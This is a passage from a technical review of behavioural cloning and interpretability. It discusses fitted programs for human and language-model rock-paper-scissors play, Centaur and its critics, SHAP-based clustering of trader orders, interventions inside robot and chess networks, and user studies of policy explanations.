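The first two factors estimate how difficult the program is, and the other two estimate its size. Consider the learning rule

value = value + rate × (reward − value).

The rule has five operators (the equals sign, plus, times, minus and the brackets), each used once, and three operands, used five times in all. The effort is 2.5 × 1.67 × 10 × 3 = 125. Splitting the rule into two lines, with "error = reward − value" first, gives 126, although many readers would find that version easier. Replacing the words with single letters makes the rule harder to understand but leaves the score at 125, because Halstead effort increases with clutter but doesn't depend on whether the names mean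 anything.

AlphaEvolve produced many programs that predicted almost equally well but differed in complexity. Wang and colleagues chose the simplest one that scored within 0.005 of the best. The score is a normalised likelihood, roughly the typical probability that the program gave to the move made. The chosen program for one of the language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.491. A program scoring 0.005 lower loses only 0.015 bits per move, but about 660 bits over the 45,000 moves held out for evaluation. By description length, an extra line of code that recovered those bits would probably be worth including, so the researchers' rule favours simplicity more strongly than description length does. They also used the held-out games to apply the rule, which makes the chosen programs' scores slightly too high.

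### People and language models at rock-paper-scissors

The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people made 129,087 choices, in games of up to 300 rounds against one of 15 computer opponents. Seven of the opponents follow a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as cycling from rock to paper to scissors. The other eight look for patterns in the player's moves and exploit them. Wang and colleagues had four language models play 20 games against every opponent, which gave 90,000 choices per model. They ran these games in November and December 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

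Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did, mainly because they found the opponent's pattern sooner. People who stayed in the game long enough eventually won at similar rates. GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model, played worse as the game went on.

The evolved programs fitted the data significantly better than a standard model from behavioural game theory. They matched a recurrent network on the moves of people and GPT OSS 120B, and beat it on the moves of the other three language models. The network's fit was supposed to be a ceiling, and Wang and colleagues attribute its shortfall in those three cases to overfitting.

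All the chosen programs learn the value of each move from its payoffs and keep some record of what the opponent does. They differ in the size of those records:

| Feature of the program | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | GPT 5.1 | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the table of values | 27 | 27 | 27 | 3 |
| Entries in the record of the opponent | 3 | 9 | 27 | 3 |
| Learns from moves it didn't make | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
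| Bias towards its own last move | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The three entries in the human program record how often the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors. The nine entries in Gemini's program record how often each move follows each other move. An opponent that cycles through the three moves plays each a third of the time, so these frequencies don't help predict its next move, but nine entries are enough to learn that paper follows rock. Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger language models won more often because they had more complex models of their opponents.

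The printed code makes this contrast less clear, because the human program can describe two quite different players depending on one fitted number. The program keeps a running average of the opponent's moves, and the number determines how fast old moves fade. The average reflects long-run frequencies if old moves fade slowly, but little more than the opponent's last move if they fade almost at once. The last move is enough to exploit the cycling opponent.

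Readers also need to check the names in the code against what the code does. The human program has a "stickiness" term, which Wang and colleagues describe as a bias towards repeating one's last move. But its fitted value can be negative, which would make the program avoid a move, and the code appears to apply the term to the move before last. Readers can discover this only because the model is a program, and anyone who trusted the variable name would misunderstand the behaviour.

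Two features of the experiment could also make people look simpler than they are. First, the language models received a written list of every earlier round before each move, along with an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy, while people saw each result once and had to remember it. Second, the human program describes 411 people with a single set of fitted numbers, because most of them played only one game, whereas each language model's program describes one agent. If some people track sequences and others don't, a pooled program may describe neither group.

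Wang and colleagues checked that the cloned programs reproduce the players' win rates, by feeding them recorded games and sampling a move at each round. This tests the clones only in situations the original player had reached. The opponents are also programs, so the clones could have played full games against them, as the cloned pilots flew full circuits. Researchers could also use full games to test the explanation for the win rates, by cutting the Gemini program's record from nine entries to three and counting how many more games it loses.

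In another check, the researchers multiplied all payoffs by ten and collected new games from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The score of the model's program fell from 0.491 to 0.462. This removes nearly a fifth of the program's advantage over guessing, though the researchers call the decline relatively minor.

### Centaur and its critics

Most of these models describe behaviour in one task, but Centaur, which Binz and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a single clone of behaviour in many tasks. It is the 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Each participant's session is written out as text, and the model is trained to predict only the participant's responses. Centaur predicted the responses of new participants better than models designed for the individual experiments.

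Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) object that Centaur predicts without explaining, in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*. Two of them, Griffiths and Wilson, had also worked on Centaur. The team trained a smaller language model to write out its reasoning before predicting what share of people would choose each of two gambles, and rewarded it for getting close to the true share. On new gambles, its predictions were typically off by about 12 percentage points, and a model trained the way Centaur was did about as well.

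When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human choices with those of a simulated agent that always maximises expected value, the written reasoning changed to match. This is some evidence that the reasoning reflects the choices the model was trained on. But Centaur-style training predicted choices equally well without any reasoning, so predictive accuracy can't show that the stated reasons are the ones people had.

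Other critics suspect that Centaur uses shortcuts. One group found that, on a few tasks, it kept most of its accuracy when it saw only a participant's past choices. Relying on past choices in this way would be another case of the copycat problem.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this suspicion on 27 experiments. They trained smaller versions of Centaur, then removed or replaced parts of the text and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. Without the instructions, 84% remained. The figure fell to −12% when they replaced the details of options and results with vague words such as "some points", and to −26% when they left only past choices. A negative figure means the models did worse than guessing.

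These results show that past choices alone don't account for the models' accuracy across experiments. They are weaker evidence about how the models use the details. A model that merely lacked information could still guess, so a score below zero suggests that the unfamiliar text also disrupted its predictions. The results also don't establish that the models depend on the details as much as people do. By Oh and Gobet's measure, the fine-tuned LLaMA model in Xie's simulations kept 80% of its advantage after Xie replaced the rewards, while the true policy fell far below guessing.

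Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This barely changed the predictions in a task where people judge which of three objects is the odd one out, and where the order carries no information. Shuffling did change the predictions, as it should, in a task where each offer depends on the previous answer.

Model size made little difference on the experiments used for training. With enough adjustable weights, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched Centaur on new participants. Eight models of different sizes had losses between 0.509 and 0.537 nats, which looks like a ceiling on how well the choices can be predicted, although all eight learned from the same data by the same method and could miss the same patterns. On 18 new experiments, their losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. Only 3 of the 14 models that Oh and Gobet fine-tuned did better on these experiments than the best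 model without fine-tuning. Oh and Gobet conclude that such models can be used to estimate the ceiling for familiar kinds of experiment but not for new ones, and that the models are not theories of how people think.

Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026), who all worked on Centaur, accept much of this. In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, they write that such models may use shortcuts, drift towards an average person or fail in unfamiliar conditions. They maintain that Centaur can extrapolate to new tasks to some extent, and recommend using it to generate hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses in experiments with people.

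### One record, many programs

A program that predicts an agent's choices as well as a network does may still not be the rule the agent uses. For example, a player who has learned to beat an opponent that cycles from rock to paper to scissors may be watching the opponent and thinking "paper comes after rock, so I play scissors", or may be ignoring the opponent and cycling through scissors, rock and paper. The two rules produce the same moves as long as the opponent keeps to its cycle.

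The two rules differ only after the opponent breaks its pattern, which happens in about 30 of the 300 rounds. If the opponent plays scissors when paper was due, the first rule plays paper to beat the rock that should come next, while the second goes on to rock. A program with the wrong rule can therefore be right about most rounds and have a good average score. If the opponent broke its pattern more often, it would take fewer rounds to tell the rules apart.

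Wang and colleagues present their programs as hypotheses, and their own comparisons support that caution. When they refitted each program to the other players' moves, the programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 predicted one another's players almost equally well. The gaps were 0 for Pro's moves, 0.005 for Flash's and 0.017 for GPT 5.1's. The first two are small enough to count as negligible by their standard, so there is little reason in these data to prefer nine entries to 27 as a description of Gemini. The difference between people and language models is better supported, because programs made for one predicted the other significantly worse.

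They also found that most of the well-fitting programs for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro keep a model of the opponent, and nearly all learn values from payoffs. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the programs evolved from one another and the language model that wrote them was told to act as an expert in behavioural game theory, where both ideas are common.

Some programs that fit well can't be the agent's rule because they use information the participant didn't have yet, as Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) point out in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*. In Python, for instance, item −1 of a list is the last item, so a program that looks up "the previous trial" on the first trial can read the final one by accident. Their method changes the later data at random and rejects any program whose earlier predictions change.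 They also prompt the language model to remove parameters that vary together so closely that they can't be estimated separately from the data.

With these checks, Kwon and colleagues still found programs that scored better than standard models in tasks involving planning, learning and memory. They used the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises both poor predictions and extra parameters, so lower scores are better. But the results depended on where the search began. In the learning task, searches from a null model averaged 70.6, while searches from the textbook model averaged 74.5, and at least one of the latter ended up worse than the textbook model's own 76.1. In the planning task, starting from a textbook model worked better (221 against 241). Because the search can stop at different programs depending on its starting point, it can't guarantee that it has found the agent's rule.

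More choices of the same kind may not show which program better describes the participant, since two programs can make identical predictions for every situation in an experiment. Jagadish and colleagues suggest using brain recordings, because programs that predict the same choices may still give different values for quantities such as how surprised the participant was. This works for people and animals if researchers can find those quantities in the brain. For a language model, an analyst can edit the list of earlier rounds, for example by changing only the opponent's last move, and see whether the next choice changes.

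The remaining option is to design an experiment for which the rival programs make different predictions. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes a system that automates this. Language models argue for competing theories, each written as a program, and design experiments to distinguish between them. The system runs the experiments with people and uses the results to write a new theory. The new theories predicted held-out choices better than the initial ones. One of the new theories implied that people become less sensitive to a piece of information as its value rises, and the researchers confirmed this in a preregistered study with new participants. This finding is evidence against every program that doesn't predict the pattern, but it doesn't help choose among those that do.

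## Explaining a clone that is too complex to read

A clone can be hard to read just because it is long, like the early landing rules for the flight simulator. Other clones have too many interacting parts. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees. Someone who could follow each of 100 trees would still struggle to say how the average responds to one feature, because changing that feature may move a case to a different leaf in dozens of trees. A recurrent network has a hidden memory whose numbers have no labels. A robot's policy may take camera images as input, and no single pixel means anything to a reader.

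When a clone is too complex to read, Coletta and colleagues suggest explaining it after fitting it. The analyst can query the clone freely and inspect or alter the numbers inside it.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP values come from a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a clone of a trader uses two features, a recent price rise and a high trading volume. It predicts a 0.9 probability of buying when given both, 0.5 when given only the price rise, 0.3 when given only the volume and 0.2 when given neither. Adding the price rise first raises the prediction by 0.3, and adding it second raises it by 0.6, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.45. For the volume, the two increases are 0.1 and 0.4, which average 0.25. The two SHAP values sum to 0.7, the difference between 0.9 and 0.2.

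With m features, the method averages over every order in which one could add them. The SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over all sets of features that leave out i, and v(S) is the prediction from the features in S alone. With 29 features there are about 268 million such sets. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) explains that TreeSHAP, a version for decision trees and forests, uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values much faster.

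SHAP values hide interactions. The price rise alone adds 0.3 and the volume alone adds 0.1, but together they add 0.7. SHAP splits the remaining 0.3 equally between them. A clone in which the price rise always adds 0.45 and the volume always adds 0.25 would have the same two SHAP values for this prediction, although it would respond differently if one of the features were absent.

The values also depend on how a feature is "left out", since most clones can't run with an input missing. Suppose that in the clinic, patients with impaired scores always follow the conversation badly, the others always follow it well, and the record includes both facts. The clone uses only the score. It gives a patient with an impaired score a 75% chance of a test, compared with an average of 36%, so the difference to divide among the features is 0.39.

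- The interventional method fills in a missing feature with values from other patients. It credits the score with 0.39 and the conversation with 0.
- The conditional method averages over patients who share the features that remain. Knowing either fact then reveals the other, so each gets 0.195.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two methods agree only when features are independent, and recommends the interventional one for finding out how a model works. Here the interventional method correctly shows that the clone does not use the conversation. But it relies on the clone's output for patients who score badly and follow the conversation well, and the record contains no such patients. If the clinician does go by the conversation, the result is wrong about the clinician even though it is right about the clone.

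### Sorting anonymous traders

K-SHAP, Coletta and colleagues' method for anonymous stock-market orders, has three steps. The first fits a single clone to all the orders, regardless of who placed them. The state is 29 facts about the market, such as recent price changes and the gap between buying and selling prices, and the action is the order's size, price level and direction. In the main experiments, the clone is a random forest of 100 trees. The second step computes SHAP values for each order. These values measure how much each fact about the market contributed to the predicted action. The third step sorts the orders into k groups with similar SHAP values, using K-Means, a standard clustering method.

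Grouping the SHAP values has an advantage over grouping the raw data because every SHAP value is in the units of the action, while prices, volumes and time spans have different units. Orders from traders who respond to the market in similar ways should therefore lie close together.

However, the clone receives only the state, so two traders who place opposite orders in the same state get the same SHAP values. K-SHAP can separate them only if their states differ at least slightly and the clone fits individual orders closely enough to predict different orders in those states. Market records with nanosecond timing and 29 features rarely repeat a state exactly. Where states do repeat, Coletta and colleagues suggest fitting several clones.

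They tested the method on a market simulator where they knew the strategy behind every order. The table gives the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the groups match the true strategies. It is 0 for random grouping and 1 for a perfect match. For the middle column, they also compressed the SHAP values into two dimensions before grouping them.

| Simulated market | K-SHAP | K-SHAP with compression | Best rival |
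|---|---|---|---|
| Three strategies | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Four strategies | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Five strategies | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Six strategies | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Two learning agents, price bubble | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Two learning agents, cyclical price | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

K-SHAP did much better than its rivals with three strategies, but its results matched the truth poorly with six. The three added strategies are hard to tell apart. Two are variants of a trend-following strategy and differ from the original only in how much price history they use. The third places orders at random, so no fact about the market explains its choices.

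The two learning agents differ in how much they value future profits. K-SHAP separated them only when it used the compression step, but that step more than halved its score in the market with three strategies. An analyst with real anonymous orders would have no way to tell whether to trust the version with compression or the one without it.

For three NASDAQ stocks, nobody outside the exchange knows who placed which order, so Coletta and colleagues used two indirect measures of how well the orders were grouped. The silhouette compares an order's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. Utility is the reduction in prediction error from training a separate network on each group. On all three stocks, one rival of their method, K-SHAP, had the best silhouette and another had the best utility. For AVXL, K-Means on the raw data had a silhouette of 0.21, compared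 with 0.09 for K-SHAP, and a method that fits policies and groups together had a utility of 0.53, compared with 0.36 for K-SHAP.

Coletta and colleagues reply that each rival method directly or indirectly optimises the measure on which it beats K-SHAP, and scores close to zero on the other. That is a fair defence of K-SHAP as a compromise, but neither measure shows whether the groups correspond to strategies. When they used K-SHAP to divide AVXL orders into two groups, it mostly separated buying from selling, which reveals little about anyone's strategy. Computing both measures on the simulated markets would show whether groupings with high scores are also correct.

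### Two tests with the prisoner's dilemma

Coletta and colleagues also tried K-SHAP on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or betray. In the first test, one player always betrayed and the other always cooperated. K-SHAP separated the two players' moves perfectly when it was given the round number and the opponent's previous move, but grouped them at random when it had no information about the state.

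This success is less reassuring than it looks, because neither player responds to anything. If the two played each other, the opponent's previous move would identify the player, since only the betrayer faces an opponent who has just cooperated. The clone could then predict every move from that feature, and SHAP would attribute nearly all of each prediction to it. The moves would be in the right groups, but a reader of the SHAP values would wrongly conclude that both players react to their opponents.

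In the second test, one player always cooperates and the other switches between cooperating and betraying. The state is the round number and the player's own previous move. The adjusted Rand index was 0.25, and 75% of moves belonged to the most common strategy in their group. K-SHAP would get exactly these scores if it identified the switcher only after a betrayal. A player who has just betrayed must be the switcher. After the switcher cooperates, both players are in the same state, and the switcher's next move ends up in the cooperator's group.

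### Whose behaviour the values describe

SHAP values describe the clone, so they can change even when the agents do not. Coletta and colleagues repeated the three-strategy experiment with other kinds of clone, keeping the orders and traders the same. The adjusted Rand index was 0.50 with the random forest and 0.48 with another tree-based method, but 0.03 with a small neural network.

K-SHAP responds that more accurate clones generally give better SHAP values. This is a good reason to prefer the forest to the network, but an accurate clone's SHAP values can still misdescribe the agent. In Xie's simulations, rewards drove every choice, yet the clone that predicted best barely responded to them. SHAP values would have accurately reflected the clone's weak response, not the agent's behaviour. K-SHAP also explains the same orders it used to fit the clone. If the forest has partly memorised those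 orders, it may give credit to whichever features happen to single out an order, which could help with grouping but would reveal little about why the trader placed it.

An analyst could fit several clones that predict equally well and trust only the findings that hold for all of them. This often won't show which of several similar features matters most. K-SHAP's market data include average prices over the last 12, 26 and 60 seconds, which are almost identical, so equally good clones can rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated in this way, no method can rank them all in an order that is both faithful to each model and the same for equally good models. An analyst can avoid the problem by reporting the combined importance of these averages, but won't then know how far back the trader looks.

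### What the values leave open

Even a reader who only wants to understand the clone may not learn what they need from SHAP values. Suppose a clone uses only a patient's questionnaire score, from 0 to 30, and gives a patient who scores 20 a 60% chance of a test. If the average chance over all patients is 36%, the SHAP value of that score is 0.24. A reader can't tell from this value whether a slightly lower score would make a test more likely. In one clone, the chance might rise as scores fall below 20. In another it might drop, but the SHAP value would still be 0.24 if that clone gave patients with very low scores a high enough chance to keep the average at 36%.

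*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit on what SHAP and similar methods can reveal about a model's behaviour near a given case. The theorem covers every method that shares two properties with SHAP. The values must sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and if a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's value must depend only on its own function. If the clone could be any moderately flexible model, such as a neural network, then for any value and any behaviour near the case, some possible clone has both. A reader who sees only a feature's value therefore can't be sure of doing better than guessing whether raising that feature would raise the prediction, or whether it has any effect nearby.

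A theorem about all possible models might not matter for the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. They varied one feature at a time to see how the prediction changed, then checked whether they could have forecast the change from SHAP values. In almost every experiment, these forecasts were close to random guessing. Forecasts from the gradient, the slope of the prediction at the case being explained, were sometimes much better on tabular data but not on images.

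The theorem has exceptions that matter for clones. SHAP values do recover the behaviour of a linear model, and the gradient reliably shows the effect of very small changes. An analyst can also run the model many times with changed inputs. In one example, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%. The check gives no false positives and finds a real effect more than 90% of the time, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. With most clones, that many runs would take little time.

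The theorem also doesn't rule out K-SHAP's use of the values. Sorting orders requires only that orders from the same strategy have similar values, which Coletta and colleagues could check in their simulator. It doesn't require knowing what would happen if the price were slightly higher.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an explanation reduces a reader's uncertainty about a model. The reader starts with a set of functions the model might be, learns its prediction for one case, and then sees the explanation. By the paper's definition, the explanation is informative if the functions still possible after it are, as a set, less able to fit arbitrary labels on other cases than those possible before it. A SHAP explanation is uninformative by this standard if the model could be a decision tree of any depth,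 because such trees can have tiny leaves that match the explanation without restricting the predictions elsewhere. It becomes informative if the reader knows a limit on the depth.

A tree of limited depth can still have far too many leaves to read, and SHAP values would carry some information about it, so SHAP may not be limited to trees that people could read anyway. How much a person could do with that information is unclear, because the definition concerns sets of functions, not readers.

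Günther and colleagues also show that explanations of complex models can be informative if they cover a region instead of a single case, for example "the clone orders a test for every patient over 70 with a score below 15". If this statement holds without exception, it rules out many possible clones, however complex. A reader can also compare it with the clinician's own decisions.

### Changing the activity inside robot policies

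SHAP values and repeated runs use only the clone's inputs and outputs. Researchers can also look at what happens inside a network, change it, and see whether the action changes. Much of this work studies vision-language-action models, which learn by imitating demonstrations and produce a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons associated with words. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's running total, and they translated each list into the words it would make most likely. They then chose groups of 10 or 20 neurons associated with "fast" or "slow" and held their activity at a fixed level while a simulated arm performed ten tasks. The arm moved 28% further on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones.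 This is good evidence that the network connects these words with speeds, although nobody had trained it to. But the comparison doesn't show how either group's effect differs from leaving the network alone, and the size of the effect varied from almost nothing to very large.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested whether such policies move towards an object or replay a movement towards where the object used to be. They recorded a network's internal activity during one task, then copied it into the same network while it faced a different scene and instruction. With a model called π0.5, the arm's movements were closer to the recorded task than to the requested one 99.6% of the time. Copying in random activity of the same strength had no such effect. For two of the other four language-guided models, the figures were only 52% and 57%, so the result is not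 general.

On a real arm, the copied activity produced the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Without the copied activity, the arm never did the recorded task. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, sometimes closing its hand on nothing.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the network stores movements tied to fixed positions, and that this explains why such robots fail when someone moves an object slightly. Their copying experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it replaced activity only in the last two of the 18 layers that generate π0.5's movements. Any network that first locates an object and then plans a movement would have a specific position in its last layers, so copying activity into those layers would reproduce the old movement. Without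 copied activity, the network did move the real arm to the object's new position. To find out how the network chooses a position, researchers would have to change something before those last layers.

The same study shows that a network can contain information that has little influence on its actions. In every language-guided model, a simple formula could identify the type of instruction from the internal activity with more than 99% accuracy. But when π0.5 was instructed not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 97% of 30 trials, because the scene alone was enough to prompt it.

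An explanation can also wrongly leave out a concept that the network uses. Grant and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite internal activity as a small number of active features. Depending on the model, switching off a single feature linked to a concept had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried. They suggest that several features carry the same concept, so finding no effect doesn't show that the network ignores it.

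*RoboIRS* (2026) describes another study that used sparse autoencoders to separate features for general motions from features tied to memorised demonstrations. This distinction matters when describing a policy, because a rule that holds only for one recorded episode cannot be used to predict what the agent would do in a new one.

### Clones of chess players

Maia-2 is a clone of human chess players. Given a position and a rating, it predicts the move that a player with that rating would make, including mistakes. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) asked why it plays worse when given a low rating. The study used more than a million positions in which the network blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones. At low ratings, the network might fail to detect the danger, or it might detect the danger but not use that information to choose its move.

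They first trained simple linear formulas to predict 172 facts about the board, such as whether a piece is under threat, from the network's internal activity. The formulas' accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating. But the network may contain information that has no effect on its choice, as the robot with the ignored instruction shows.

Jiao and colleagues therefore changed the network. In one experiment they retrained only its last layer, which turns internal activity into moves. In the lowest band of ratings, the share of best moves on new positions rose from 14% to 83%. It reached 80% even when they retrained the layer only on activity produced at the highest rating. The activity at low ratings must therefore contain most of what the network needs to find the best move.

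Each retrained layer specialised in one kind of position, such as those with a threatened piece, and mostly did worse than the original on other kinds, so choosing the right layer for a position gave the network part of the answer. Instead of retraining layers, a second experiment strengthened internal features linked to the relevant fact. This raised the share of best moves to 43%, compared with 16% when random features were strengthened, and barely affected how well the formulas could read the board. Together the experiments are fairly strong evidence that the network represents many threats internally but doesn't use them when imitating a weak player, although they don't exclude other causes of its weaker play.

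A network can also reach the same move in different ways. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studies a successor, Maia-3, which has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads (components that move information between squares of the board). Litman removed the heads one at a time and measured how much the score of a move changed. Some of the positions let a knight attack the king and queen at once. Where the network preferred that move at every rating, the heads that affected its score were on average 0.88 layers deeper at a rating of 2500 than at 700. For other pieces the shift was about half a layer.

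The shift to deeper layers at higher ratings may have little to do with looking ahead, even though human experts do plan further ahead, as Litman notes. The shift was no larger for checkmates in three moves than for checkmates in one. Even blunders came to depend on deeper layers as the rating rose, although the network became less likely to play them. An explanation of how the network works at one rating may therefore fail at another, even for a move it plays at both.

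These experiments show how the clone produces a novice's moves, but a novice may produce them differently. Jiao and colleagues make this point about simulated students, whose mistakes can match a real student's even though the simulation has knowledge the student lacks. Retraining the last layer isn't possible with a person, but a researcher could show weak players the same positions and ask which pieces are under threat. If players who overlook the best move can usually name the threatened piece, their mistakes resemble the network's. If they can't, the clone predicts their moves but produces them for a different reason.

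## Whether people understand reconstructed policies

Researchers have tested whether people understand a policy by asking them which description of it they prefer, how well they think they understand the policy, or what it will do next. Only the last question has right and wrong answers, so it is the only direct test of whether a description has informed its reader.

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a prediction test in which a participant sees a state s and an explanation of the policy π, then tries to pick the action π(s) from a list. Researchers can make the test harder by asking for the next several actions, or for the action the agent would rank lowest. The test doesn't suit explanations that mention the next action, because the participant can copy it.

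With a clone, researchers must also decide whether to mark people's answers against the clone's actions or the agent's. Using the clone's actions tests only whether the description is readable, while using the agent's also tests whether it is faithful. If the clone's most likely action matches the agent's on 75% of decisions, a reader who always predicts that action will score 75% when marked against the agent's actions.

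### What clinicians preferred

Hüyük and colleagues surveyed nine clinicians from four countries about INTERPOLE, their model of beliefs and decision boundaries. They showed an Alzheimer's patient's history in three forms: the latest visit, the full record, and a path through a triangle whose corners stand for normal functioning, mild impairment and dementia. The path shows the model's estimate of how the clinician's beliefs changed. All nine preferred the path. Seven preferred to see the policy described by decision boundaries drawn on the triangle rather than by a reward function.

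The clinicians did not know which method the researchers had developed, but the questions still favoured the path. Each question stated a hypothesis and asked which form expressed it most readily. One clinician said the path best expressed the "(false) hypothesis" that the scan had revealed the patient's impairment. Another pointed out that the other two forms contained no interpretation of the test results.

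The comments also show that people can prefer a description without fully understanding it. Three of the nine said it was unclear how the model computed positions in the triangle or what distances meant, although all three had ranked the path first.

If the nine were a random sample of clinicians, the 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer the path would run from 66% to 100%. For decision boundaries, the interval would run from 40% to 97%, so clinicians in general could be evenly split on them.

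Pace and colleagues asked five practising UK clinicians to score models out of ten for how well they could understand the decision-making process. The table shows these scores alongside each model's AUROC for predicting scans, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Understanding, out of 10 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Tree without history | 9.3 | 0.53 |
| POETREE | 8.3 | 0.62 |
| INTERPOLE | 7.3 | 0.44 |
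| Recurrent clone | 0.3 | 0.59 |

The clinicians gave their highest score to a tree that predicts scans barely better than chance. They could follow it easily, but they would have learned little from it about how their colleagues order scans.

The recurrent clone was almost certain to score badly because the researchers presented it as a table with eight unlabelled numbers per visit, such as +0.5 and −0.9, without SHAP values or any other explanation. The survey therefore compares readable clones with an unexplained network and does not show how an explained network would have scored.

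Pace and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable result would need more participants. One of the five clinicians had helped them turn a published guideline into a tree, so the panel was not entirely independent. The comments are more useful than the averages. The clinicians said a flow chart resembled how they eliminate possible diagnoses, but they saw limits to how well they could interpret the learned history.

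Surveys this small are better for finding faults than for measuring how common an opinion is. In INTERPOLE's survey, for example, one of the nine clinicians objected that doctors also order MRI scans to rule out surgical causes.

### Predicting the next action

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) asked 50 people to predict what a decision tree cloned from a trained network would do in four states of the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The paper concludes that its method preserves human comprehensibility, but the test is weak evidence for this.

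One problem is that the tree's inputs, 16 numbers that another network computes from the screen, have no meaning to a reader. In the worked example, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Somebody could answer every such question correctly without learning whether the agent was chasing a pellet or avoiding a ghost.

The questions also don't fit the printed tree. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, but the tree begins with feature 13, and the values in the worked example are all below 12. The participants may have seen a different tree. The printed tree is cut off at a depth of three, whereas the researchers used the full tree to measure rewards and agreement with the network.

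Explanations in words can help people predict an agent's actions. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched part of an agent's run, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high with the study's own explanations as in three comparison conditions, one of which had no explanation. If half the predictions in a comparison condition were correct, this would mean 80% to 95% were correct with the study's explanations. The study found no significant difference between these explanations and ones written by human experts, although this doesn't establish that the two are equally good.

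Predicting an agent's next action is a narrow form of understanding. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked 100 people to identify which of four goals an agent was pursuing. With two kinds of explanation that focused on the agent's next action, they were right 28.7% and 22.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With one of the two, they consistently mistook the agent's goal for a different one.

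### The same policy as a tree, a program and a text

Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, separated the effect of a description's format from that of its content. They described the same motorway driving policy as a decision tree, as a program of if-else statements, as ordinary text, and as simplified text with indentation. The tree was the policy itself, so poor fidelity could not mislead a reader who followed it correctly.

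Each of the 231 participants saw only one format. They watched four short clips of the car and chose its next actions from five options, then did the same again with the description in front of them. In the second round, participants with the tree answered about 1.1 more of the four questions correctly than those with ordinary text, and about 1.3 more than those with simplified text.

Participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the program, although they predicted worse with it. Ratings alone would have favoured the less informative description. This is a good reason to be cautious about the clinicians' preferences, since neither clinical survey included a prediction test.

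The best format also depended on the reader. People with little computing experience predicted significantly better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. One participant called the program "functionally useless", and another said it made them doubt their first answer. A tree may therefore suit a hospital's analysts better than its patients.

Tambwekar and colleagues also varied the clip that introduced the car. Half the clips ended with a crash and half with the car reaching the finish, although the same policy drove the car in all of them. Participants who saw the car finish had a more favourable attitude to the explanation, but the choice of clip did not significantly affect participants' predictions.

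In an earlier experiment, described in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 people worked through a tree, a list of rules and a small network by hand to find what each model would do in five states of a pole-balancing task. Saulières reports that the trees were more interpretable than the network. Even with the network simplified by removing its activation functions (the steps that make a network's response curved), readers had to do arithmetic to use it, whereas the tree required only comparisons.

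### Does a tree have to be small?

A common objection to readable clones is that people can understand only small trees. The studies above provide little evidence on whether this is true, because the motorway tree had at most seven yes-or-no tests, and neither Tambwekar and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues varied tree size to find where accuracy starts to fall.

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) relates understanding to the number of operations, or individual calculations and comparisons, needed to reach an answer. People worked through decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks by hand to test the hypothesis that they would answer more slowly and less accurately as the number of operations increased.

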